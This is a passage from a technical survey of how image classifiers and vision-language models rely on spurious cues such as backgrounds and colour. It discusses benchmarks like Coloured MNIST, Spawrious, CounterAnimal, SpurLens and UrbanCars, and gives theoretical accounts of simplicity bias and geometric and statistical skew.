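Accuracy under systematic shift rose from 38.72% to 97.56%, while in-distribution accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because the altered training set contains red 5s, so they are now rare in training rather than absent. The rise from 53.26% to 85.05% on new colours is in some ways better evidence that the network relies less on colour, because neither training set contains those colours.

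Ahmed and colleagues attribute the improvement to "corrective gradients". The gradient consists of the derivatives of the loss, which have a simple form for the softmax and cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of label $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}\{k = y\},$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Training moves each score the opposite way. It raises the score of the correct label, by more the less probable the network thought that label was, and lowers the score of each wrong label in proportion to its probability.

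Suppose the network has a feature that is 1 when the digit is red and 0 otherwise, with a weight connecting it to the score for "3". When the minority group uses new colours, every red digit in the training set is a 3, so red images can only raise this weight. Every other image, including those in the minority group, leaves the weight unchanged because the feature is 0.

Recombining the colours adds red 5s to the training set. If the minority colours are spread evenly, 80% of red digits are 3s and 2.5% are 5s, so a network that used only colour would assign those probabilities to a red 5. The update on that image then lowers the score for "3" in proportion to 0.8 and raises the score for "5" in proportion to 0.975. This lowers the weight from red to "3" and strengthens whatever features respond to the shape of a 5. Colour alone also gives a red 3, which is a majority image, a probability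 of only 0.8 of being a 3, so the network can still reduce its loss on that image by learning the shape. A real network learns its features along with its weights, which makes the process messier, but the updates should have the same direction.

At least two rules fit every image in the original training set. One is to read the shape of the digit. Another is to follow the colour if it is one of the nine assigned colours, and to read the shape only if it isn't. The average loss therefore gives no reason to prefer the shape rule, even though the colour rule gets every image wrong under systematic shift. The results on COCO-on-Colours look much like what the colour rule would produce. As with the red chairs, only comparing the two groups gives a reason to prefer the shape rule. ERM doesn't make this comparison, but the remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose relies on it.

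The experiment also explains why an older, widely used coloured-digit dataset deliberately includes many wrong labels. Its minority images have swapped colours, which Ahmed and colleagues point out is less of a problem for ERM. The wrong labels were needed to make ERM fail, because they made colour a better predictor of the label than shape. When the minority group has new colours instead, ERM fails even though every label is correct.

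### More combinations, or just more images?

Uselis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training networks to report two properties of each image, such as a digit and its colour, and varying how many combinations of the two appeared in training. With three digits and three colours, and each digit shown in only two of the colours, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on the unseen pairs. Accuracy fell much less for some properties, by only 3% for the orientation of a shape in one dataset. When each digit appeared in only one colour, accuracy on unseen pairs remained 60 to 80% below accuracy on seen pairs, even with a training set up to four times larger.

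Training on more of the possible pairs helped. With fewer than a tenth of them in training, accuracy on the rest was no better than chance, and with more than three-quarters it exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to decide which version of each network to keep, in order to give the networks the best chance of success.

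The networks that did well had features that were close to additive, meaning that the list of numbers for a red 3 was roughly the sum of one list for "red" and another for "3". With additive features, one can calculate the features of an unseen blue 3 by taking those of a red 3, subtracting those of a red 5 and adding those of a blue 5. Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exactly additive, and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs only two combinations per value to classify all the others correctly. But their networks developed such features only after training on most of the combinations, so the theorem doesn't mean that two per value are enough in practice.

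Large networks pretrained on other images did better than networks trained from scratch. The best, including CLIP and DINOv2, exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset, but none did so on all properties. The pretrained networks too improved when the final classifier was trained on more combinations.

### Spawrious: pairing single classes or groups of classes with backgrounds

In the datasets of Ahmed and colleagues, each class has its own background. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call this a one-to-one correlation in *Spawrious* and contrast it with a many-to-many correlation, in which a group of classes shares a group of backgrounds. Their benchmark has 152,064 images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, so there are no edges left by pasting a dog onto a background. A second program captioned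 the images, and they discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog", a check that would probably miss a dog of the wrong breed.

There are three versions of each design. The table shows the hardest.

| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
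| Dachshund | Mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow, some beach | Desert | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert, some beach | Jungle | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |

In the one-to-one design, the training data come in two recorded groups. Each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one group and 87% in the other. The rest show a beach, which all four breeds share. Like the minority group in Coloured MNIST with new colours, the beach images show dogs without their usual background but never on another breed's. The hardest version tests every breed on another breed's usual background, which is systematic shift as defined above. The medium version also includes non-systematic shift, because it tests corgis on snow, which appears in none of its training images.

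Lynch and colleagues define the two designs by correlations. Let $S$ be the background and $C$ the class. In the one-to-one design, for each class $c_i$ and its background $s_i$,

$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S = s_i), \mathbb{1}(C = c_i)\big) > 0, \qquad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S = s_i), \mathbb{1}(C = c_i)\big) < 0.$$

In the many-to-many design, there are two groups of classes, $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{C}_2$, and two groups of backgrounds, $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$. For $j = 1, 2$,

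$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S \in \mathcal{S}_j), \mathbb{1}(C \in \mathcal{C}_j)\big) = 1, \qquad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S \in \mathcal{S}_j), \mathbb{1}(C \in \mathcal{C}_j)\big) = -1.$$

The value of 1 means that the training set has no exceptions. A bulldog is never in the desert or on a mountain.

A classifier that used only the background would do well on the one-to-one training images but would get only half of the many-to-many ones right, because snow could mean either a bulldog or a dachshund. To do better on the many-to-many images, a network has to learn something about the dogs. But it needs to learn only how to tell a bulldog from a dachshund and a labrador from a corgi, since the background shows which pair the dog belongs to. A network that used the background to pick the pair and the dog's features to pick the breed would get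 every training image right but every test image wrong, because the test backgrounds always match the other pair.

ERM's errors on the hardest one-to-one version follow the backgrounds. Its most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as labradors. The test images show dachshunds on snow, which was the background in most training images of labradors.

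## How much image models rely on backgrounds

Ahmed and colleagues chose backgrounds that are easy to learn, and Spawrious assigns each dog breed specific backgrounds. Models trained on ordinary photographs may rely on backgrounds much less, though the size of the difference depends partly on how one measures reliance.

A model relies on the background to the extent that changing only the background changes its output. This reliance isn't always a fault, since an office background can help a model identify a blurred keyboard. Most studies record only whether the answer is right, so they miss changes in confidence that leave the answer unchanged.

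### Ways to measure reliance

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a boat on a beach. Replacing the beach with plain grey tests whether the boat alone is enough for a correct label. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of the beach or the scarcity of plain grey backgrounds in the training data.

Putting the boat in a canyon makes the object and background cues conflict, as in systematic shift. The classifier's answer then shows which cue has more influence, but not how much the classifier relies on either. A classifier that reliably recognises boats on a grey background might still label a boat in a canyon "airplane".

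Researchers can also paste many boats onto random scenes and compare the results with those for boats pasted onto other beaches. Both sets have pasted edges, so the difference between them mostly reflects the scene. The most realistic option is to collect unedited photographs of boats on beaches and elsewhere. But the boats elsewhere may also be further away, partly hidden or of a different type, and any of these could lower accuracy.

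A study's conclusion can depend on whether it removes a cue or sets it against another cue. In a well-known experiment, researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, tended to classify these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. The view that networks trained on ImageNet depend on texture became common.

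*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in those images filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received more of it. The textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. A network could rely on such a prominent texture in these images without needing texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

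They therefore weakened one cue at a time. They smoothed images to reduce texture, and cut them into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. A conventionally trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after shuffling in a three-by-three grid. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%.

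This is good evidence that the network needs local shape, but the comparison with texture is uneven. On the measures that Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference in accuracy may reflect how much of each cue the methods removed.

They did not test backgrounds, but the same caution applies to the near-zero accuracy on COCO-on-Colours under systematic shift, where the cues conflict. The accuracy on new colours better indicates how well that network does without the cue.

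### From camera traps to graded backgrounds

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provided an early test on natural images. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona found that models did much worse at locations that were absent from training. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) reports a similar failure in detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. YOLO, one of the detectors, tended to predict whichever animal had appeared against a similar background in training. The others more often missed the animal altogether, which is a different problem from following a misleading cue.

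Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Noise or Signal* (2020), separated object from background by cutting and pasting in ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In one test set, each object has a background from another image of its own class. In the other, the background comes from a random class. Their measure of reliance is

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}.$$

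"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" reports that models could classify many images from the background alone, and that a background from another class could lead them to a wrong answer.

A recent study extends this design from two conditions to a scale. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted other objects into the resulting 1,137 scenes. They then measured how far each new object was from the one that the scene had originally contained. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights $w_i$ for each label $i$, and labels that the classifier treats as similar have rows that point in similar directions. The distance between two labels is

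$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert},$$

which is 0 when the rows point the same way. Bersch and colleagues standardised these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers.

All 35 models tested lost accuracy as the distance grew, with a drop of 9 to 19 percentage points between the most similar pairs and the least similar. The drop remained after controlling for the object's position and size and for visible edges. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower with the objects on black, white or noise backgrounds than on the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among a thousand labels. The scene therefore carries information, but the models rely mostly on the object.

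These drops are far smaller than the 52-point gap between ordinary and systematically shifted test images in COCO-on-Places. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the smaller drops suggest that a dataset built around a strong correlation exaggerates how much a general-purpose classifier relies on backgrounds.

The result also depends on how distance is defined. When Bersch and colleagues measured it with WordNet, a database of word meanings, the curves changed shape. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance. The steady decline therefore applies to labels that classifiers treat as different, which may not be the combinations that people find strange.

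One of the models, a vision transformer, made many errors on images where it had detected the object. A vision transformer divides the picture into small patches and then combines the information from them. In some of these errors, many patches separately indicated the right object, but the final answer was wrong. A simple correction that used the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images that Bersch and colleagues had analysed, though it might help less on new images.

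### CLIP and animals in uncommon places

Many current systems do not learn from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pairs of images and captions. One network, $\phi_I$, turns an image into a list of numbers, another, $\phi_T$, does the same for text, and training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption. To classify an image $x$, one writes a caption $t_c$ for each label, such as "a photo of a vulture", and picks the closest:

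$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; \operatorname{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task. CLIP is much more accurate than earlier models on altered versions of ImageNet, so many researchers came to regard it as robust.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that those tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. They built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs and, for each of 45 animals, kept one background on which the model did well and one on which it did badly. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

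The table shows some of their results in per cent. The first row is for the model they used to choose the backgrounds. The last column is the error rate on the harder backgrounds divided by the error rate on the easier ones, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
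| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, filtered | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Every model did worse on the harder backgrounds, including models that weren't used to choose them. Wang and colleagues also conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to background cues than CLIP. That conclusion is less secure, because they selected backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy. Selecting backgrounds that lower the accuracy of ImageNet models instead could well favour CLIP.

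The drop in accuracy shrinks as CLIP models grow, from 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Larger models make fewer errors on both easier and harder backgrounds, but the ratio between the two hardly changes, and the harder backgrounds still nearly double the errors. Wang and colleagues also compared each model with the trend across models, and larger models did better on that measure too. Whether size reduces reliance on backgrounds or only improves recognition in general therefore depends on which comparison is used.

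A more basic objection is that the harder photographs may be hard for reasons other than the background. Flamingos in the sky, for example, are flying, so they have a different pose from flamingos in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, developed a method to find which part of a picture produces CLIP's answer. It groups similar patches, blocks the network from using one group at a time, and measures how far the match with the caption falls, which gives a map of the important regions. If the map for a wrong answer mostly covers the background, they count the error as background-driven.

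On the CounterAnimal benchmark, a CLIP model got 32.1% of the easier photographs and 46.6% of the harder ones wrong. Backgrounds accounted for 6.23% of the errors in the easier set and 7.26% in the harder one, which is about 2.0% of all the easier photographs and 3.4% of the harder ones. Backgrounds would therefore explain only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points of difference in error rate between the sets. Most of the errors, 60.4% across the whole benchmark, were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

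This weakens the case that the whole drop comes from backgrounds, but the method probably undercounts their effect, because a background can decide between two similar species without being the most important region for either. Suppose that a jaguar's body contributes 0.30 to the match with "jaguar" and 0.29 to the match with "cheetah", and that grass adds 0.02 to "cheetah" alone. CLIP answers "cheetah" because of the grass, but the map would highlight the animal, which accounts for nearly all of the match.

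The COVAR benchmark gives some evidence that image models rely on backgrounds. It uses an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. Accuracy fell by 23.8 percentage points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Yet attribution maps linked only 15.6% of the errors to the background. Either the maps miss much of the background's influence or the editing damaged the objects.

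Making the objects smaller raised the share of background-driven errors, from 17.8% to 32.7% for ViT-bigG/14. People also depend more on the scene when objects are small. A benchmark with large, central objects will therefore understate how much models rely on the background in photographs where the object is far away.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Newer systems connect an image network to a language model, so that one can ask about a picture in ordinary words. *SpurLens* measures their reliance in natural photographs. For each object, it ranks photographs by how clearly a possible cue appears in them. It then asks the model whether the object is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. For photographs that do contain the object, the measure is

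$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue}).$$

The same comparison for photographs without the object shows whether the cue makes the model report something that is not there. For example, a bird feeder led one model to report birds. The table gives the results on COCO as percentages, averaged over objects.

| Model | Object found, with cue | Object found, without cue | False report, with cue | False report, without cue |
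|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has the smallest gaps here, but on a set of ImageNet classes its recognition gap was 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL. *SpurLens* chooses the most influential cue separately for each model and object, so its figures cannot be used to rank models or to establish that newer ones rely less on such cues. Choosing the largest of many gaps also inflates the average, though a comparison with random rankings indicated that the effects are not due to chance alone. The photographs were unedited, so those without the cue may also show the object less clearly.

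Instructions did little to remove the gaps. Telling LLaVA to avoid misleading background cues raised its rate of false reports from 12.5% to 24.6% when the cue was present. It also answered "yes" more often when the object was there, so the instruction seems to have made it more likely to answer "yes" in general.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a list of cues. They took 11,225 of GPT-4o's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a spurious cue could explain, which left 194. For each of these, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without, and kept the question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the images with the cue. The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains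 124 kinds of correlation.

The best of 15 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 35.0% of the original questions correctly, while random guessing would get 40.7%. This score exaggerates the models' weakness, because the questions were ones that a strong model had got wrong, and similar models tend to choose the same wrong answers. On the generated images with the cue, o4-mini did best with 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources. That gap is better evidence, although the selection of the questions affects it too.

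SpuriVerse is also only partly about backgrounds. In 37.1% of its questions, the most noticeable object distracts the model from the relevant one, and in 33.1% the cue is an object that often appears with another. The tested models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models at the end of 2026.

Warning the models about spurious features helped more here than in *SpurLens*, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) helped even more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test set had only about 25 questions. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, so part of what it learned to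 ignore must have been useful.

### Whether scale helps

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 CLIP-like models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. To test the effect of backgrounds, they used UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each image shows a car in an urban or country scene with another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. They summarise the results with rank correlations, which are 1 if larger models always do better and 0 if size makes no consistent difference.

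Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The title of the study reflects this contrast. But the worst group on UrbanCars usually combines two misleading cues, and separating the groups gives a different picture for backgrounds:

| What conflicts with the type of car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
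|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the other object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models did better almost as consistently when only the background was misleading as when nothing was. Wang and colleagues likewise found smaller drops in larger models on CounterAnimal. The finding that size does not help seems to apply mainly when the other object is misleading, or when both cues are.

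In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13. In one comparison, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for the smaller model and 34.4% for the larger one. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at recognizing cars. UrbanCars has only two possible answers, so a slight overall bias toward one can greatly reduce accuracy in a group. The choice of captions affects this bias, and when Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of captions, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

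The two studies disagree about how much the amount of training data matters. Wang and colleagues found that going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop on CounterAnimal by less than 2 points for the ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The reduction was 6 points for the ViT-B/32, but they had chosen the backgrounds using the version trained on 400 million images, which probably inflated that version's drop. Sarridis and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation with dataset size, but their datasets start at 13 million images, and models trained on so few recognise very little. Much of the correlation may come from the smallest datasets.

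Studies using CounterAnimal and UrbanCars both found that filtering the training data helps. On CounterAnimal, accuracy dropped by 10.2 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on about 2 billion filtered images, and by 16.0 points for the same design trained on a similar number of less strictly filtered images. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.7% for models trained on one filtered dataset and 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the UrbanCars gap to filtering alone, but the model designs also differed.

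### Waterbirds and Spawrious without training

Roder and Schweighofer's *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* mainly presents a training method, but it also reports zero-shot tests of three pretrained models, CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL. SAM 3 outlines whatever a phrase names, so they took the label whose outline covered the largest area as its prediction. Qwen3-VL answers questions, and they told it to ignore the background. The table compares these models with a ResNet-50 trained by ERM on each dataset. All figures are percentages, and the Spawrious columns use the hardest version of each design.

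| Model | Waterbirds, all images | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious one-to-one, worst group | Spawrious many-to-many, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained by ERM | 93.6 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 51.3 |
| CLIP | 60.0 | 31.5 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| SAM 3 | 64.1 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.5 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

CLIP did far worse than the trained network on Waterbirds but better on Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because photographs of dogs are common in the data that such models learn from, and because breeds have no strong connection to scenes. A labrador in the desert is a systematic shift for a network that learned labradors from pictures of snow, but only an unusual picture for CLIP, which learned about labradors from the web. High accuracy on Spawrious therefore shows that CLIP recognises breeds, but not that its predictions would be unaffected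 by a background that its own training data had tied to a label.

Waterbirds does have such a connection, since photographs of ducks usually show water. But the class names may also contribute to CLIP's low score. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", and captions probably seldom use "landbird". Always answering "landbird" would be 77.8% accurate on the test set, well above CLIP's 60.0%. Asking CLIP for the species and then sorting its answers into the two classes would help separate confusion about the labels from reliance on the background. Sarridis and colleagues avoided a similar problem on UrbanCars by using words such as "sedan" and "pickup" instead of "urban" and "country".

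Qwen3-VL did much better, but Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background. *SpurLens* leaves out Waterbirds as too easy for models of this kind, which seems inconsistent with a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%.

The CLIP model in this comparison, ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B, also appears in the other studies. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on UrbanCars, where guessing gives 50%, and its accuracy dropped by 10.6 points on CounterAnimal. The network looks fairly robust or badly biased depending on the test, so a single Waterbirds score is a weak basis for a general claim about it.

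Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can make a pretrained model rely on background colour. They made their own version of COCO-on-Colours and first tested CLIP on it zero-shot. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network scored 69.7% when objects had their assigned colours and 68.3% when they had other classes' colours, so it made almost no use of the colour. After fine-tuning on the biased training images, its accuracy rose to 94.4% with the assigned colours and fell to 5.3% with other classes' colours. Fine-tuning with captions and CLIP's own training objective did not prevent this, even when the captions named the background colour. The best result under systematic shift after fine-tuning was 21.0%, from a different CLIP model trained with captions that named only the object. That model had scored 71.2% before fine-tuning.

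## Why a simpler cue displaces a more reliable one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks use a harder feature when an easier one would do. They made each image by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class showed a zero above a car, and every image in the other showed a one above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

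Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy on the joined images. To find out which half they used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of every test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. This breaks the connection between the replaced half and the label but leaves that half looking normal. The networks' scores hardly changed with random photographs but became unrelated to the label with random digits, so the networks were using only the digits.

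Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the labels. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces, or cuts, a boundary between the classes needs. A numerical feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one cut. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the feature's values, separating them takes four cuts. In an extreme case of the bias, networks trained on artificial data with a single one-cut feature and 249 four-cut features used only the one-cut feature.

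Networks can use the simple feature even when it is less reliable. In another artificial dataset, the one-cut feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band features allowed 100%. Networks trained without the one-cut feature reached 100% on test data, but those trained with it reached only about 95%, and their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues randomised that feature. These networks classified 98% to almost 100% of the training data correctly, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, much as networks trained with ERM did on Waterbirds.

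In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove that if a single feature separates the classes with one cut, a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only that feature, however many others could separate them with a more complicated boundary. The proof assumes that training converges and that the features are independent of one another within each class. They note that the training of deeper networks is much less well understood.

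### When neither cue is much simpler

Simplicity bias explains reliance on the background only if the background is simpler than the object. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that it is. This is plausible for plain-coloured backgrounds, but a test on Waterbirds casts doubt on it for that dataset.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds to name the bird, with the scene as the spurious cue, and then reversed the task. When the bird matched the scene in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% for naming the bird and 77.4% for naming the scene. The networks relied on the spurious cue in both tasks. If scenes were much easier to learn than birds, accuracy should have been far higher on the reversed task. However, the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which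 may have made birds unusually easy for them to learn.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for reasons a model would rely on the background even when it is no simpler a feature than the object. They studied only tasks where the object always determines the label, a linear boundary is enough to read the label from the object, and the background sometimes indicates the wrong label. The object alone should be enough to solve these tasks, yet models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) still rely on the background. The researchers found two reasons, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

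### Using the background keeps the weights small

Both reasons are easiest to see in a linear classifier with two features. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The object feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ always has the same sign as the label, and the background feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and usually has the same sign. The classifier computes a score and outputs its sign:

$$h(x) = w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}}.$$

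Many pairs of weights may classify all the training images correctly. The maximum-margin classifier uses the pair with the smallest norm $\sqrt{w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2}$ that keeps $y\,h(x)$ at least 1 on every training image. Gradient descent on the usual losses slowly approaches this classifier when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

If the object feature is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the maximum-margin classifier gives the object feature a weight of $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and the background a weight of $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, even if the background matches the label in 99% of the images. Correlation alone therefore doesn't explain why a classifier relies on the background.

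Real photographs differ in how clearly they show the object. A large group of them is likely to include some very unclear ones, and a small group is less likely to. Suppose the least clear majority image has an object feature of size 0.2, and the least clear minority image has one of size 1. The conditions are then

$$0.2\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \;\text{ (majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \;\text{ (minority)}.$$

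A classifier that uses only the object needs $w_{\text{inv}} = 5$, so its norm is 5. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are $w_{\text{inv}} = 1.67$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0.67$, with a norm of 1.8. The background supplies most of the score on the unclear majority images, so the object weight only has to be large enough for the clear minority images. If an unclear object appears on the other class's background, its score is $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$, which has the wrong sign.

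Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. In general, let $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ be the norm needed to classify the minority images from the object alone, and $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ the norm needed for all the images. When the background feature is $\pm 1$, they prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert} - 1.$$

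If fitting the minority images takes a hundredth of the norm required to fit the whole training set, the background weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an image's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any image that had only the required margin of 1. If fitting the minority takes as large a norm as fitting the whole set, the upper limit on the background weight is zero, so the classifier ignores the background.

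The argument depends on larger sets of images needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not prove it. They suspect the reason is that larger sets contain more hard images, as in the example.

In their setting, as in Waterbirds, the minority images have the other class's background. To adapt the example to the datasets of Ahmed and colleagues, in which the minority images have new backgrounds, let $x_{\text{sp}}$ be 0 for those images. The minority condition becomes $w_{\text{inv}} \ge 1$, and the smallest weights are $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0.8$, with a norm of about 1.3. Using the background now takes an even smaller norm, because it doesn't count against the classifier on any training image. Under systematic shift, this classifier misclassifies every object with a feature smaller than 0.8, compared with 0.4 when the minority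 images have swapped backgrounds. The direction of this difference agrees with the result on coloured digits, where ERM did far better once the minority digits had other digits' colours.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found failures in deep networks that they explain geometrically. In one experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of label. When they tinted all the test photographs green, accuracy dropped by at least 20%. They attribute the drop to a correlation, invisible to people, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

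### Gradient descent is slow to drop the background

Statistical skew appears even without geometric skew. In the earlier case, the object feature is always $+1$ or $-1$. If the background matches the label with probability $p$, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight, but gradient descent takes a very long time to converge to that classifier.

Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the exponential loss, $e^{-y h(x)}$, which behaves much like cross-entropy once the classifier is mostly right. If training takes very small steps, the background weight changes at the rate

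$$\frac{d w_{\text{sp}}}{dt} = e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\left(p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}}\right).$$

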